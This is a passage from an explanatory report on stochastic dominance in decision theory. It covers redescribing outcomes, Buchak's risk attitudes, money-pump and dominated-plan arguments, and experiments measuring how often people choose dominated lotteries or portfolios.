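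Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescribing outcomes often saves a principle by making it empty. David Bell's theory of disappointment subtracts a penalty from a prize that falls short of the lottery's average. In the dollar version of the Allais menus, L₃ averages $1.39 million and L₁ averages $0.5 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with L₃. A very cautious agent who fears disappointment would make the usual choices and so violate the sure-thing principle as it applies to money. Counting disappointment as part of the outcome removes the violation, but only because the two menus then differ in more than what tickets 12–100 pay, so the principle no longer applies to them.

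Baccelli and Mongin would like a successful redescription to show that the principle requires the puzzling choice. A redescription meets this standard if the fan enjoys the surprise of the result, because the 75% match then dominates. It is more believable that she enjoys the tension, but the standard is then not met, because dominance permits either match.

### Attitudes to the lottery itself

Buchak thinks that risk attitudes concern an option as a whole and do not belong in its outcomes. She treats them as a third attitude, alongside utilities and probabilities. Someone can thus care about the spread of an option's results without thinking that a dollar from a risky option is a different outcome from a dollar from a safe one.

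She once argued that no redescription could be both consistent and suitably restricted. She concedes that Pettigrew found a consistent one, by grouping all results with the same utility. She still objects that his utilities are a "muddle" of two attitudes and do not correspond to any recognisable feature of what the agent prefers.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and Schwarz concedes they may be right. For some purposes it may be easier to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule. Schwarz regrets that both projects are called "decision theory".

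Buchak's own theory cannot represent the fan's preferences. It would have to assign a weight of 0.75 + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.125 to a 75% chance of winning, but a risk function never exceeds 1, the weight of a certain win. Anyone who defends the fan by appealing to attitudes towards lotteries must therefore allow attitudes that Buchak excludes.

### Verdicts on the 75% match

A defender of fuller descriptions says that the fan is rational and does not violate stochastic dominance, because she is choosing a contest over a walkover. This defence depends on her experiencing the suspense. If she had money on the match but was not going to follow it, the defender should expect her to choose the certain win, and the defence would fail if she still chose the 75% match.

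Someone who extends Buchak's idea beyond her own theory can say instead that the outcomes are just a win and a loss. On this view, the fan violates dominance, but permissibly, because she also cares about the kind of lottery she faces. This avoids inventing outcomes that cannot occur in other combinations. But anyone who takes this view must explain why the fan may violate dominance when the agent with square-root weights may not. The natural answer is that the fan gets something she enjoys, but giving that answer comes very close to admitting that the enjoyment is part of the outcome.

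On the strictest view, only the results count and dominance is binding, so she makes a mistake by giving up a quarter of her chances of winning for nothing. Diecidue and colleagues reach this verdict about the utility of gambling, assuming that rationality requires dominance. Baccelli and Mongin likewise think that one must eventually defend either the principle or the preferences that violate it.

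For a spectator, the fuller description seems the most reasonable of the three. She bought a ticket partly to enjoy the suspense, so it would be odd to leave that out of the description. The strict view is much more convincing for a club's manager whose employers asked him to win, but who gives up a certain win for a 75% chance of winning because he likes close matches.

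## What a violator can be made to lose

An agent who prefers a dominated lottery will pay to receive it. Decision theorists often use such losses to argue that a preference is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a money-pump argument as showing that an otherwise rational agent who violates some requirement would, in a possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free. She must also know in advance which choices she will face, because an agent can lose money to someone better informed without being irrational.

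### A single trade

An agent who likes surprise might value a gamble at its average payoff in dollars plus its variance (the formula for squared error with g = 1). She holds gamble A, which depends on a fair coin, and a trader offers her gamble B.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | $3 |
| B | $0 | $4 |
| B swapped | $4 | $0 |

A stochastically dominates B, but she values A at 3.50 + 0.25 = $3.75 and B at 2 + 4 = $6, so she would pay up to $2.25 to exchange A for B. If the trader charges 50 cents, she ends up $4.50 worse off on heads but 50 cents better off on tails.

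The trader can remove her chance of coming out ahead by offering B swapped instead. It has the same prizes as B with the same probabilities, so she also values it at $6 and pays the same 50 cents. This leaves her 50 cents worse off on heads and $3.50 worse off on tails, and the trader gains those amounts without risk. The rearrangement argument for dominance uses the same swap.

For the trade to work, the violator must be willing to pay something for what she prefers. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin. If the smallest coin is worth more than that margin, the trader can instead charge her a small chance of having to pay the coin. She is sure to end up worse off in every state only if she is also indifferent between lotteries with the same distribution. Someone who fears regret might not be, and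 might accept B but refuse B swapped. Planning ahead cannot protect the violator, because she has no later choices to plan for.

The trade with the original B adds little to the case against her, since she already accepts a lower average payoff for a wider spread. The swapped version counts more against her, because she can no longer hope to end up with more money. But it relies on the premise that only probabilities matter, so anyone who rejects the rearrangement argument because they reject that premise can reject this one too.

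### Selling suspense repeatedly

Suspense ends when the result is known, so a trader can sell it to the same person again. The following example is this report's own, based on the formula for the sports match from Corrao and colleagues. A fan with g = 1 holds a certain win, which is worth 1 to her. A promoter offers to replace it with a match that her team has a 75% chance of winning. The match is worth 1.25 to her, so she will pay up to 0.25 on the same scale. If her team wins, she holds a certain win again, and the promoter repeats the offer.

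| Rounds offered | Chance that she still holds the win | Average total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

If her team wins all five matches, she has paid 1.25 and holds only the win she started with, but more often she loses that win along the way.

This happens because she ignores her own future choices. Suppose instead that she knows five offers are coming and cares only about how uncertain the final result is. Accepting all five leaves her with a 24% chance of a win, which the formula values at about 0.20 before fees. She can find a better plan by backward induction, which means working out her last choice first and reasoning back from there. She will accept the last offer if she still holds the win. Accepting the fourth as well would cut her chance of winning to 56%, worth about 1.11 before fees, whereas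 declining it leaves her chance at 75%, worth 1.25. The same reasoning applies to the earlier offers, so she declines the first four and pays only once.

A fan who enjoys each match separately has no reason to decline. If she accepts every offer, she watches about 3.05 matches on average, and each provides suspense worth 0.75, for a total of 2.29. The average final result is worth −0.53, and she pays 0.76. Her total is 1, the same as the value of the certain win. She breaks even at the highest price the promoter can charge, and at any lower price she gains by her own standards.

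This supports the defence that she received the suspense she paid for. The defence is consistent with Gustafsson's definitions, under which a payment makes a prospect certainly worse only if everything else she cares about stays the same. A season of tense matches is not the same as a win she was sure of. The defence still requires that she experience the suspense.

### Why the trades do not form a circle

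In the best-known money pump, a series of trades leaves the agent with what she had at the start, but less money. Gustafsson describes an example, first published in 1955, in which a dean offers a job candidate three contracts. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. He starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, he has his original contract and $60 less.

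A fixed transitive ranking does not by itself allow such a circle. Each trade the agent accepts gives her something she ranks higher, even after the fee, so a series of trades cannot return her to the original option with less money. The fan's ranking is transitive. Each time, trading takes her from 1 to 1.25, and then the match ends, which takes her back to 1 or down to −1 without another trade.

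People who avoid obvious dominance violations by giving up transitivity are easier to exploit. In an example from Diecidue and colleagues, an agent prefers a sure $10 to an even chance of $8 or $13, that gamble to an even chance of $10.20 or $10.40, and the last gamble to the sure $10. If she starts with the last gamble and pays ten cents for each swap to an option she prefers, she loses 30 cents each time she returns to it.

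Planning ahead stops the simplest version of this pump. If the candidate knows that the dean will make only three offers, he can see that he would accept the third and end up with the full professorship minus the fees. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he refuses the second offer. He has then paid $20 only once, for a contract he prefers to his first one.

*Money Pump with Foresight* presents a different pump that works even on an agent who reasons by backward induction, provided that the exploiter is persistent. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) points out a weakness in such arguments. An agent who uses backward induction must predict what she would do at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally, and the arguments implausibly assume that she would still trust herself to choose rationally there. Gustafsson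 and Rabinowicz therefore use a sequence of choices that does not require this assumption.

### Paying for a dominated plan

An agent who never chooses a dominated lottery in a single decision can still carry out a dominated plan. One example is the agent with r(p) = p² who makes the usual Allais choices. She values L₄, the sure million, at 1 and L₃, which might pay nothing, at about 0.99. But she would prefer L₃ if she learned that the ticket was one of the first eleven.

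Suppose first that she does not think about how her preferences will change. She chooses L₄ and intends to keep it. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, the host tells her so and offers to exchange L₄ for L₃ if she pays $1,000, and she accepts. Otherwise the host makes no offer. She would have done better to choose L₃ at the start and keep it, because she would have had the same prizes without paying $1,000 when one of the first eleven tickets came up.

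If she does think ahead, she can lose money in another way, as in this version of an example that Ahmed discusses. The host will announce which group the ticket is in before she chooses between L₃ and L₄, unless she pays $1 to keep him quiet. She knows that she will choose L₃ if he says the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is one of the others, both options pay a million. Letting him speak therefore amounts to choosing L₃, which she now values less than L₄, so she pays the dollar and takes L₄.

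| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for silence and take L₄ | $999,999 | $999,999 | $999,999 |
| Listen and take L₄ anyway | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Listen and take L₃ | $0 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The plan she carries out leaves her a dollar poorer, whichever ticket is drawn, than if she had listened and taken L₄ anyway. She would pay more than a dollar to avoid the announcement, and as much as $9,900 if her utility is linear between $0 and $1 million. An expected-utility agent who preferred L₄ at the start would have no reason to pay, because no announcement would make her prefer L₃.

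Gustafsson has another pump that works on anyone who makes the usual Allais choices, whatever she would prefer after hearing about the ticket. A coin toss decides whether she will hold L₃ or L₂, which pays a million on tickets 1–11 and nothing otherwise. After the toss, she can pay $2 to exchange L₂ for L₁ or L₃ for L₄. She can instead pay $1 before the toss to rule out these offers.

She prefers L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃, so she knows that she would accept either exchange. But an even chance of L₁ or L₄ and an even chance of L₂ or L₃ both give her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The exchanges would cost her $2 without changing her overall chances. Paying $1 to avoid them stochastically dominates paying $2 later, so she pays. Yet she could have refused every offer and kept the dollar, whatever the coin and the ticket turned out to be.

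Her respect for dominance is thus one of the argument's premises. The others are that she will pay a little for what she prefers, reasons backwards from her later choices, and considers at each point only what can still happen. The backward reasoning applies only to points she could reach without having chosen irrationally.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend this kind of argument to people who care how good their evidence about the probabilities is. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black.

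Now suppose someone will draw a ball from each urn and announce whether the colours match. If they match, the two bets on red pay the same, as do the two bets on black. If they differ, a bet on either colour from the first urn wins exactly when a bet on the other colour from the second urn does. A person who still preferred the first urn for red would then have to prefer the second urn for black. So whatever she hears, her preference for the first urn will disappear or reverse for at least one colour. Elga and Gustafsson argue that anyone who can foresee such a change is open to a money pump.

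### Whether the better plan was available

In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2020) objects that Buchak's theory can lead agents to follow dominated plans. Briggs's slides *Risk* distinguish paying to change one's mind from avoiding information. In Buchak's example of avoiding information, the agent, Rhoda, would get a small bonus for listening rather than pay a fee for silence. Rhoda knows what she would choose after listening, so she refuses both the information and the bonus. She could have listened, taken the bonus and still chosen the option she preferred at the start.

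Buchak agrees that choosing a plan is irrational if an available plan dominates it, and that Rhoda is irrational if she acts without considering her later choices. But Buchak denies that the better plan is available to Rhoda if she does consider them. At the start, Rhoda cannot make her later self take L₄, and by the time she could take it, she has already refused to listen. Briggs answers that a plan can be available even if it is not available at any single time. Rhoda need only listen and then take L₄, and she can do each when the time comes.

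Buchak thinks that this answer combines two incompatible views of an agent. On one view, a person is a series of selves who each make their own choices and can influence later selves only as they might influence other people, for example by offering rewards or removing options. Rhoda can then reasonably treat her later choice as fixed, but it makes no sense to criticise her for failing to carry out a plan that no single self could choose. On the other view, the agent is the whole person over time. She can then choose a plan and keep to it, so she has no reason to treat her later choices as fixed, and she won't end up with the dominated plan.

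Buchak compares the first view to a game between two players. The first player decides whether to listen. The second knows which group the ticket is in and chooses between the options. Both would do better if the first player listened and the second took L₄ than if the first refused to listen. But each does the best she can given what the other will do. On the usual view of such games, the result is unfortunate but neither player is irrational.

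Ahmed objects to the idea that predicting a choice makes its alternatives unavailable. If Rhoda foresees that she will choose L₃ over L₄, she foresees a choice between two options, and L₄ is available in the sense that she would take it if she wanted to. He compares her to Charlie, who wants one glass of wine but abstains because he knows he would then want a second, and he would rather drink nothing than two glasses. The wine would change Charlie's preferences about how much to drink, whereas Rhoda's choice changes only because of how she weighs risks under her theory. Ahmed thinks that both suffer the same sort of loss from changing their minds.

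Ahmed also finds her attitude to the information strange. Before hearing it, she thinks acting on it would be a mistake, but after hearing it, whatever the host says, she thinks acting on it is sensible or at least harmless. On Buchak's explanation, the news may mislead her even though it is true. If the ticket is number 1, learning that it is one of the first eleven raises her probability for tickets 2–11 from 10% to about 91%, which leads her to take L₃ and win nothing. Her earlier and later preferences each suit what she knows at the time, and neither point of view is better.

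Buchak's reply is consistent, and she acknowledges that anyone who thinks rational agents treat their later choices as fixed and never carry out dominated plans must reject her theory. The comparison with two players is harder to accept when the choice takes a few minutes and involves one bank account. At the start, Rhoda would want her later self to ignore the theory's advice and take L₄.

### Keeping to a plan

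An agent who can keep to a plan has a simpler answer. When she hears that the ticket is one of the first eleven, she still takes the million, as she had planned. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. It gives her $1 million on every ticket, and she pays no fee. According to Buchak, Briggs does not dispute that resolute agents avoid dominated plans. Buchak suggests that resolute choice may be the best answer for anyone who thinks a person's successive selves are more closely united than separate people are.

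After the host has spoken, she would rather have L₃, but she must turn it down because of a plan she made when she knew less. Ahmed reports that many people doubt this is generally feasible, and Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a way out of money pumps. A free contract binding her to L₄ would solve the problem, but if the contract cost a dollar, she would again end up with $999,999.

Sticking to a plan does not help the agent with a taste for surprise in the single trade, because she has no earlier plan and wants the dominated gamble when she makes the trade. It helps the fan only if she plans to watch a limited number of matches and would otherwise keep buying more.

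### How much a possible exploiter matters

One can also accept that an agent is exploitable but deny that this makes her irrational. *Money Pump with Foresight* casts doubt on the link between exploitability and irrationality by comparing cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle that links a person's present probabilities to those she expects to have later. In both cases a trader can guarantee a profit from an agent who plans ahead, but only by being persistent. Few people will meet a trader who knows their preferences in detail and keeps coming back with suitable offers.

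This is a good reason not to expect large losses, but money-pump arguments are not predictions of loss. They are about what the agent would do in a possible situation, and the loss she would suffer there is meant to be evidence that something is wrong with her preferences. Whether something is wrong depends on which preferences produce the loss. A job candidate with cyclic preferences would have trouble choosing among the three contracts even if the dean were honest. But the agent who pays for silence has a ranking for each occasion, and Buchak thinks each ranking is reasonable.

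Some losses do not require an exploiter. The agent who pays to keep the host quiet would also avoid a free medical test in a choice with the same structure, even if nobody designed the test to profit from her. A person who likes gambling can lose money without meeting an unusually clever trader, because casinos offer everyone the double bet on odd and even, at the same price on every spin.

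## Detecting violations in human choices

Gamblers who bet on both odd and even on the same roulette spin violate dominance, but an observer in a casino cannot tell how well they understand the bet or what else they considered. Experimenters have more control. Some offer people a pair of lotteries, one of which dominates the other, and count how many take the dominated one. With certain pairs, about 70% do. Others let people divide a sum of money between assets and check whether another purchase at the same cost would have dominated the one they made. In one careful count of these choices, the violation rate was nearer 10%, and most violations were tiny.

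### Building a pair by splitting branches

Almost nobody chooses a lottery that is obviously worse, so a useful test needs a pair of lotteries in which the dominance is a little hard to see. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman used the colours of marbles in an urn to obscure it, and 58% of 124 people chose the dominated lottery. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, used a method for constructing pairs that does not need this disguise.

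The recipe starts with a simple lottery, such as a 0.95 chance of $99 and a 0.05 chance of $6. Each prize and its probability form a branch.

1. Split the $6 branch and raise part of it, so that $6 keeps a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.03 goes to $8. This improves the lottery.
2. Go back to the original lottery, split the $99 branch and lower part of it, so that $99 keeps a probability of 0.92 and the other 0.03 goes to $91. This makes the lottery worse.

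The improved lottery dominates the original, which dominates the worsened one. A direct comparison confirms the result.

| Prize of at least | Chance with the improved lottery | Chance with the worsened lottery |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | 1 |
| $8 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| $91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The improved lottery pays $94.41 on average and the worsened one $94.11.

Birnbaum and Navarrete scattered this pair and three others like it through a booklet of 134 choices, which they gave to 100 undergraduates. For each choice, the students circled the lottery they preferred and wrote down how much they would pay to have it instead of the other. In this pair, 73 students chose the dominated lottery. Across the four pairs, students chose the dominated lottery 70% of the time; 41 chose it every time and nine never did. If we count offers for the better lottery as negative, the students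 would have paid an average of $7.98 to get the dominated one.

The same booklet contained 12 easy pairs, in which the lotteries differed only in the size of one prize or in the chance of a better prize. The students chose the dominated lottery in only 4% of these. They could therefore generally recognise a worse lottery, but had particular difficulty with pairs made using the recipe.

The violations seem to occur because the worsened lottery has two good branches and one bad one, while the improved lottery has one good branch and two bad ones. Anyone who gives a low-probability branch more weight than its probability will overvalue the worsened lottery's second good branch. For example, if we weight each prize by the square root of its probability and rescale the weights to add up to 1, the improved lottery scores 76.6 and the worsened one 82.6.

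Birnbaum and Navarrete's own model is similar but also gives extra weight to lower prizes. They took its parameters from an earlier experiment, so the model predicted the violations before these students made their choices. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory cannot explain the result with any weighting function, because both rule out violations of stochastic dominance.

If splitting branches causes the mistake, splitting them further should remove it. We can put both lotteries on 100 numbered tickets.

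| Tickets | Improved lottery | Worsened lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | $6 | $6 |
| 3–5 | $8 | $6 |
| 6–8 | $99 | $91 |
| 9–100 | $99 | $99 |

Both lotteries now have four branches with matching probabilities, so the branch weights also match and the improved lottery must score higher. The prizes and their probabilities have not changed, so a person who cared only about them would choose the same way in both displays.

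### Teaching people to split

The ticket display suggests that teaching people to make the extra splits themselves could reduce violations. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) tested this in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, after disagreeing about how well it would work. Some of them expected training to work well, but Birnbaum thought it might take a graduate course. He had earlier found violation rates of about 70% among people who had finished only high school, 50% among people with doctorates, and 42% among those with doctorates who had read about decision making.

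The first experiment had 1,309 online participants, of whom 1,072 were included in the analysis after duplicate addresses and the fastest and slowest responses were removed. Each lottery in the main pair had 20 tickets. The improved lottery had 18 tickets for £96, one for £14 and one for £12, and the worsened lottery had 17 for £96, one for £90 and two for £12. During training, participants had to switch at least six times between the ordinary display and the fully split one, while lines marked where the branches divided.

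Before training, 68% of people who saw the main pair chose the dominated lottery, compared with 18% of a separate group that saw only the split display. After training, the rate fell to 55% among people who had trained on the main pair and faced it again. It was 63% among those who had trained on a similar pair and were seeing the main pair for the first time. Across both trained groups, 24% stopped violating dominance after the training and 13% started.

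A second experiment, with 1,998 participants, tested several explanations for this weak effect. The violation rate fell from 70% to 59% in the group that trained between choices, but barely changed, from 65% to 66%, in a matching group that waited 20 seconds instead, so practice was not responsible for the improvement. Commitment to an earlier answer did not explain the remaining violations either, because people who trained before making any choice still chose the dominated lottery 56% of the time.

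To test whether people who choose the dominated lottery know that it is worse, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked 395 participants which lottery they preferred and which was more likely to yield a better outcome. Before training, 305 preferred the dominated lottery, and 294 of them also said it was more likely to yield a better outcome. This suggests that they had misjudged the lotteries, although some may have taken the second question to ask which lottery was worth more. In another pair, one lottery paid more on 16 of the 20 tickets while the other had the higher average, and only about half the participants correctly said that the first was more likely to do better.

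They were not simply indifferent and choosing at random, either. Of 401 people who could say that they were indifferent, only 17 did so before training, and 74% chose the dominated lottery. When the same group compared the improved lottery with an identical one that listed the £96 prize in two separate branches, 214 preferred the version with the extra branch.

### Separating stable choices from slips

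A test for violations should allow for mistakes, since people press the wrong button, lose concentration or misread numbers. Birnbaum and Navarrete therefore required a violation rate above 50%, because someone who respects dominance but sometimes chooses at random should still take the better lottery at least half the time. With 100 students, pure guessing would produce about 50 violations per pair, and rarely more than 60. The observed number was between 61 and 73. Guessing would also lead only about six students to choose the dominated lottery on all four pairs, but 41 did.

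This standard is cautious, since a rate of 40% might also include many people who reliably prefer the dominated lottery. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues got more information by showing the same pair to the same people twice. Suppose a proportion p of participants have a stable preference for the dominated lottery, and everyone chooses against her own preference with probability e each time, independently. The chance that a participant gives two different answers is then

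2e(1 − e)

and the chance that she picks the dominated lottery both times is

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

In the group without training, 95 of 402 people changed their answer, which gives an e of about 0.14. Another 219 chose the dominated lottery twice, which gives a p of about 0.72. This is higher than the 66% of choices that violated dominance, because random slips pull any rate towards one half. After training, p was about 0.63 on the main pair. On the similar second pair, p was 0.74 without training and 0.59 with it. The training therefore changed some stable preferences, but most people kept theirs. "Stable" here means only that the person would usually repeat the choice, which would also be true of someone who persistently misunderstood it.

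Bruner (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, objected to earlier experiments, including Birnbaum and Navarrete's, on two grounds that matter here. They asked about hypothetical lotteries, which gave people little reason to answer truthfully or to work through complicated gambles. They also needed to distinguish a preference for the dominated lottery from an error in choosing. Bruner paid his own participants according to their choices, and 97.2% satisfied first-order dominance in the questions he used to check their rationality. But his lotteries had only one prize and a chance of nothing, so this result is closer to the 4% error rate on the easy pairs than to a test of the branch-splitting recipe. (His main experiment concerned second-order dominance.)

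The objection about payment still has some force against the newer work. In the second training experiment, one of the 1,998 participants would win a prize. The better lottery was worth 40 pence more on average, so choosing it raised a participant's expected winnings by about a fiftieth of a penny, which is too little to motivate careful thought.

Low stakes cannot explain the whole pattern, however, because people with equally little to gain chose the dominated lottery 68% of the time in the ordinary display and 18% of the time in the split one. Larger payments might reduce the 68% rate, but only by making people notice something that the ordinary display conceals.

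Economists disagree about whether raising the stakes should reduce errors. In one model, a person errs when random noise outweighs the difference in expected utility between two options, so larger prizes make errors rarer. Bruner prefers a model by Nathaniel Wilcox that measures this difference relative to the range of possible utilities. For the kind of utility function Bruner considers, multiplying every prize by ten then leaves the error rate unchanged. In both models, a person whose underlying preference respects dominance errs less than half the time, so neither explains an error rate of 70%.

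Alternatively, people may edit out dominated options, as in the original prospect theory, but miss those that are harder to spot. They would then prefer the improved lottery to the original, the original to the worsened one, and the worsened one to the improved one. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues report that an earlier study from their collaboration looked for such cycles and found at most a few people who might have them.

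### Dividing a budget

The second method lets people build their own lotteries. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a participant has 100 tokens to spend on two assets. Each unit of the first asset costs 2 tokens and pays $1 in state 1. Each unit of the second costs 1 token and pays $1 in state 2. She buys 40 units of the first and 20 of the second, written (40, 20), for 80 + 20 = 100 tokens. This gives her an even chance of $40 or $20.

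She could have swapped the quantities and bought (20, 40), which gives the same even chance of $40 or $20 but costs only 40 + 40 = 80 tokens. With the other 20 tokens, she could have bought 20 more units of the second asset. She would then hold (20, 60), an even chance of $60 or $20, which dominates the portfolio she bought.

The same reasoning applies whenever the states are equally likely and someone buys less of the cheaper asset. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, proves the general rule for two states. A choice is dominated exactly when the person buys less of one asset even though its state is at least as likely and its price is no higher, with a strict difference in likelihood or price. If the asset for the more likely state is more expensive, no choice that spends the whole budget is dominated, because the better odds may justify the higher price.

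In the example, any participant who buys more than 33⅓ units of the first asset violates dominance, so an experimenter can detect the violation without knowing the participant's attitude to risk. Participants can buy at most 50 units, so the dominated portfolios make up a third of the budget line, and someone who clicked at random would choose one a third of the time.

### Passing a consistency test while violating dominance

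Economists who run such experiments often begin by asking the weaker question of whether any utility function could explain a person's purchases. If she buys one portfolio when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other was cheaper, she must like the first strictly more, because otherwise she would have done better to buy the other and something extra. Her choices are inconsistent if a chain of such comparisons leads back to its starting point and at least one of them is strict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices are free of these cycles if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function fits them all.

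Suppose the participant who bought (40, 20) then faces reversed prices, with the first asset at 1 token and the second at 2. If she now buys (20, 40), her choices contradict each other, because each time she could have bought the other combination for only 80 of her 100 tokens. Afriat also proposed a measure of how serious such a contradiction is. This one disappears if we count only the alternatives that cost no more than 80% of her budget, so her efficiency score is 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency.

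Now suppose she always spends 80% of her tokens on the first asset. She buys (40, 20) at the original prices and (80, 10) at the reversed ones. She will pass the consistency test on any set of budgets, because her choices maximise

0.8 ln x₁ + 0.2 ln x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities she buys. Yet (40, 20) is dominated, and she will violate dominance whenever the first asset costs more than the second but less than four times as much. She behaves like an expected-utility agent who thinks that state 1 has a probability of 0.8, although the experimenter has told her that it is 0.5. The test misses this because it looks for contradictions between her choices and takes no account of the probabilities.

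The experimenter can account for the probabilities by requiring a utility function that also respects stochastic dominance. If the states are equally likely, such a function must give (40, 20) and (20, 40) the same value because they are the same lottery, so the person who favours the first asset fails the test.

This stricter test can also fail people who never buy a dominated portfolio, as the following choices show.

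| Prices of the two assets | Tokens | She buys | She could have bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 100 | (30, 40) | (10, 75), for 95 tokens |
| 1 and 1.5 | 90 | (75, 10) | (40, 30), for 85 tokens |

She buys more of the cheaper asset each time, so neither portfolio is dominated. The two choices also pass the ordinary consistency test, because (75, 10) would have cost her 160 tokens in the first round. But in the first round she prefers an even chance of $30 or $40 to an even chance of $10 or $75, and in the second round the reverse. No preference that depends only on the prizes and their probabilities fits both choices. So someone can fail the stricter test without choosing a dominated lottery.

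### What the budget experiments found

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalysed three large online experiments, one with a Dutch panel and two with American panels. Each of the 3,724 participants divided 25 budgets between two equally likely accounts by clicking on a line. Dominated choices were not unusual, and a substantial number of participants with a perfect efficiency score of 1 made at least one. Only five participants made choices that exactly fitted expected utility theory with risk aversion.

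Their own measure is how far a person's beliefs about the odds would have to depart from the truth, on the worst of her budgets, for her choices to fit risk-averse expected-utility maximisation. A score of e means that she might have to treat one state as up to 1 + e times as likely as the other. The two states were equally likely, and the median scores in the three experiments were about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so the typical participant would have had to treat one state as more than three times as likely as the other on at least one budget.

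Results with three assets are similar. Dembo and colleagues used an experiment in which 168 students at two Californian universities each divided 50 budgets among three assets and were paid for one randomly chosen round. They wanted to separate failures of consistency, dominance and expected utility. For each of 27 students, some utility function fitted the choices perfectly, but no function that respected dominance did so for any student.

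Perfection is a harsh standard for 50 choices made with a mouse, so the efficiency scores are more informative.

| Requirement | Median score | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 0.968 | 63.1% |
| One that also respects dominance | 0.898 | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0.874 | 16.1% |

Adding dominance produces the largest drop. Part of it may come from people who never bought a dominated lottery but treated the same lottery differently on different budgets.

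### Near misses

A participant who wants equal amounts of both assets may click slightly to one side of her intended point, and half of these slips will select a dominated portfolio. How much these slips matter depends on how violations are measured. The table compares three dominated choices at prices of 2 and 1, with 100 tokens to spend.

| Portfolio | Efficiency score if dominance must hold | Distortion of beliefs needed (e) | Williams's score |
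|---|---|---|---|
| (34, 32) | 0.98 | 1 | −0.04 |
| (40, 20) | 0.80 | 1 | −0.48 |
| (46, 8) | 0.62 | 1 | −1.21 |

The efficiency score depends on how many tokens she could have saved by swapping the quantities, so it is close to 1 for the first portfolio. The measure that Echenique and colleagues use treats all three portfolios alike, because no risk-averse expected-utility agent would buy more of an asset that costs twice as much, whether two extra units or 38, unless she thought its state at least twice as likely. One of their participants almost always chose nearly equal amounts, often with slightly more of the more expensive asset. Her efficiency score was 1 even when the test required expected utility, but by their measure her choices were far from consistent with it.

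Williams's score multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities by another logarithm, which measures how clearly the prices and probabilities favour one asset. A negative score indicates a dominated choice, and Williams counts a score of −1 or lower as a major violation. This threshold is lenient. At prices of 2 and 1, someone must buy more than four times as much of the more expensive asset as of the cheaper one to reach it, so even (40, 20) is not a major violation.

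Williams applied these rules to an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did several kinds of task. In the budget-line task, they clicked on a line. In the budget-jar tasks, they used sliders to buy assets, and in one version could also keep some of the cash. The last two tasks used a list of six choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, shown either in words or as dots on a set of lines.

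| Task | Opportunities | Violations | Expected from random choice | Major violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 1,960 | 13.4% | 38.8% | 17 |
| Budget jars, cash kept | 1,278 | 10.3% | 38.9% | 6 |
| Budget jars, no cash kept | 1,247 | 10.8% | 38.8% | 16 |
| List in words | 280 | 8.2% | 90.4% | – |
| List as dots (two versions) | 140 | 15.0% | 90.0% | – |

In the lists, a pair of choices can be dominated even though neither choice is dominated in its own row. The chance of each lottery's better prize rises from row to row, and the computer pays for one row at random. Suppose someone takes the riskier lottery when that chance is 30% and the safer one when it is 70%. Reversing the two choices would raise her chance of the top prize and lower her chance of the worst one, without changing her chance of getting at least the safer lottery's better prize, so her original pair is dominated.

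Most of the 263 violations on budget lines were very small. Only 92 had a score of −0.05 or lower, and 28 had a score of −0.4 or lower. At prices of 2 and 1, a score of −0.05 is roughly the difference between buying equal amounts and buying (34, 32). Williams attributes most of the violations to people clicking close to an undominated choice. About 14% of people never violated dominance and 77% never did so in a major way, but one student violated it in 16 of 38 opportunities.

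Williams also compared the students with simulated people whose aversion to risk varied at random from choice to choice. When choosing from budget lines, the students committed more violations of dominance overall, but fewer major ones, than the simulated people did in any of 1,000 simulations. This pattern fits frequent small mistakes better than occasional large ones.

### When people do not know the odds

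Whether a budget test counts a purchase as dominated depends on the probabilities of the states. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) asked 154 participants to divide budgets among three assets. The participants knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other 2/3 was divided between states 1 and 3.

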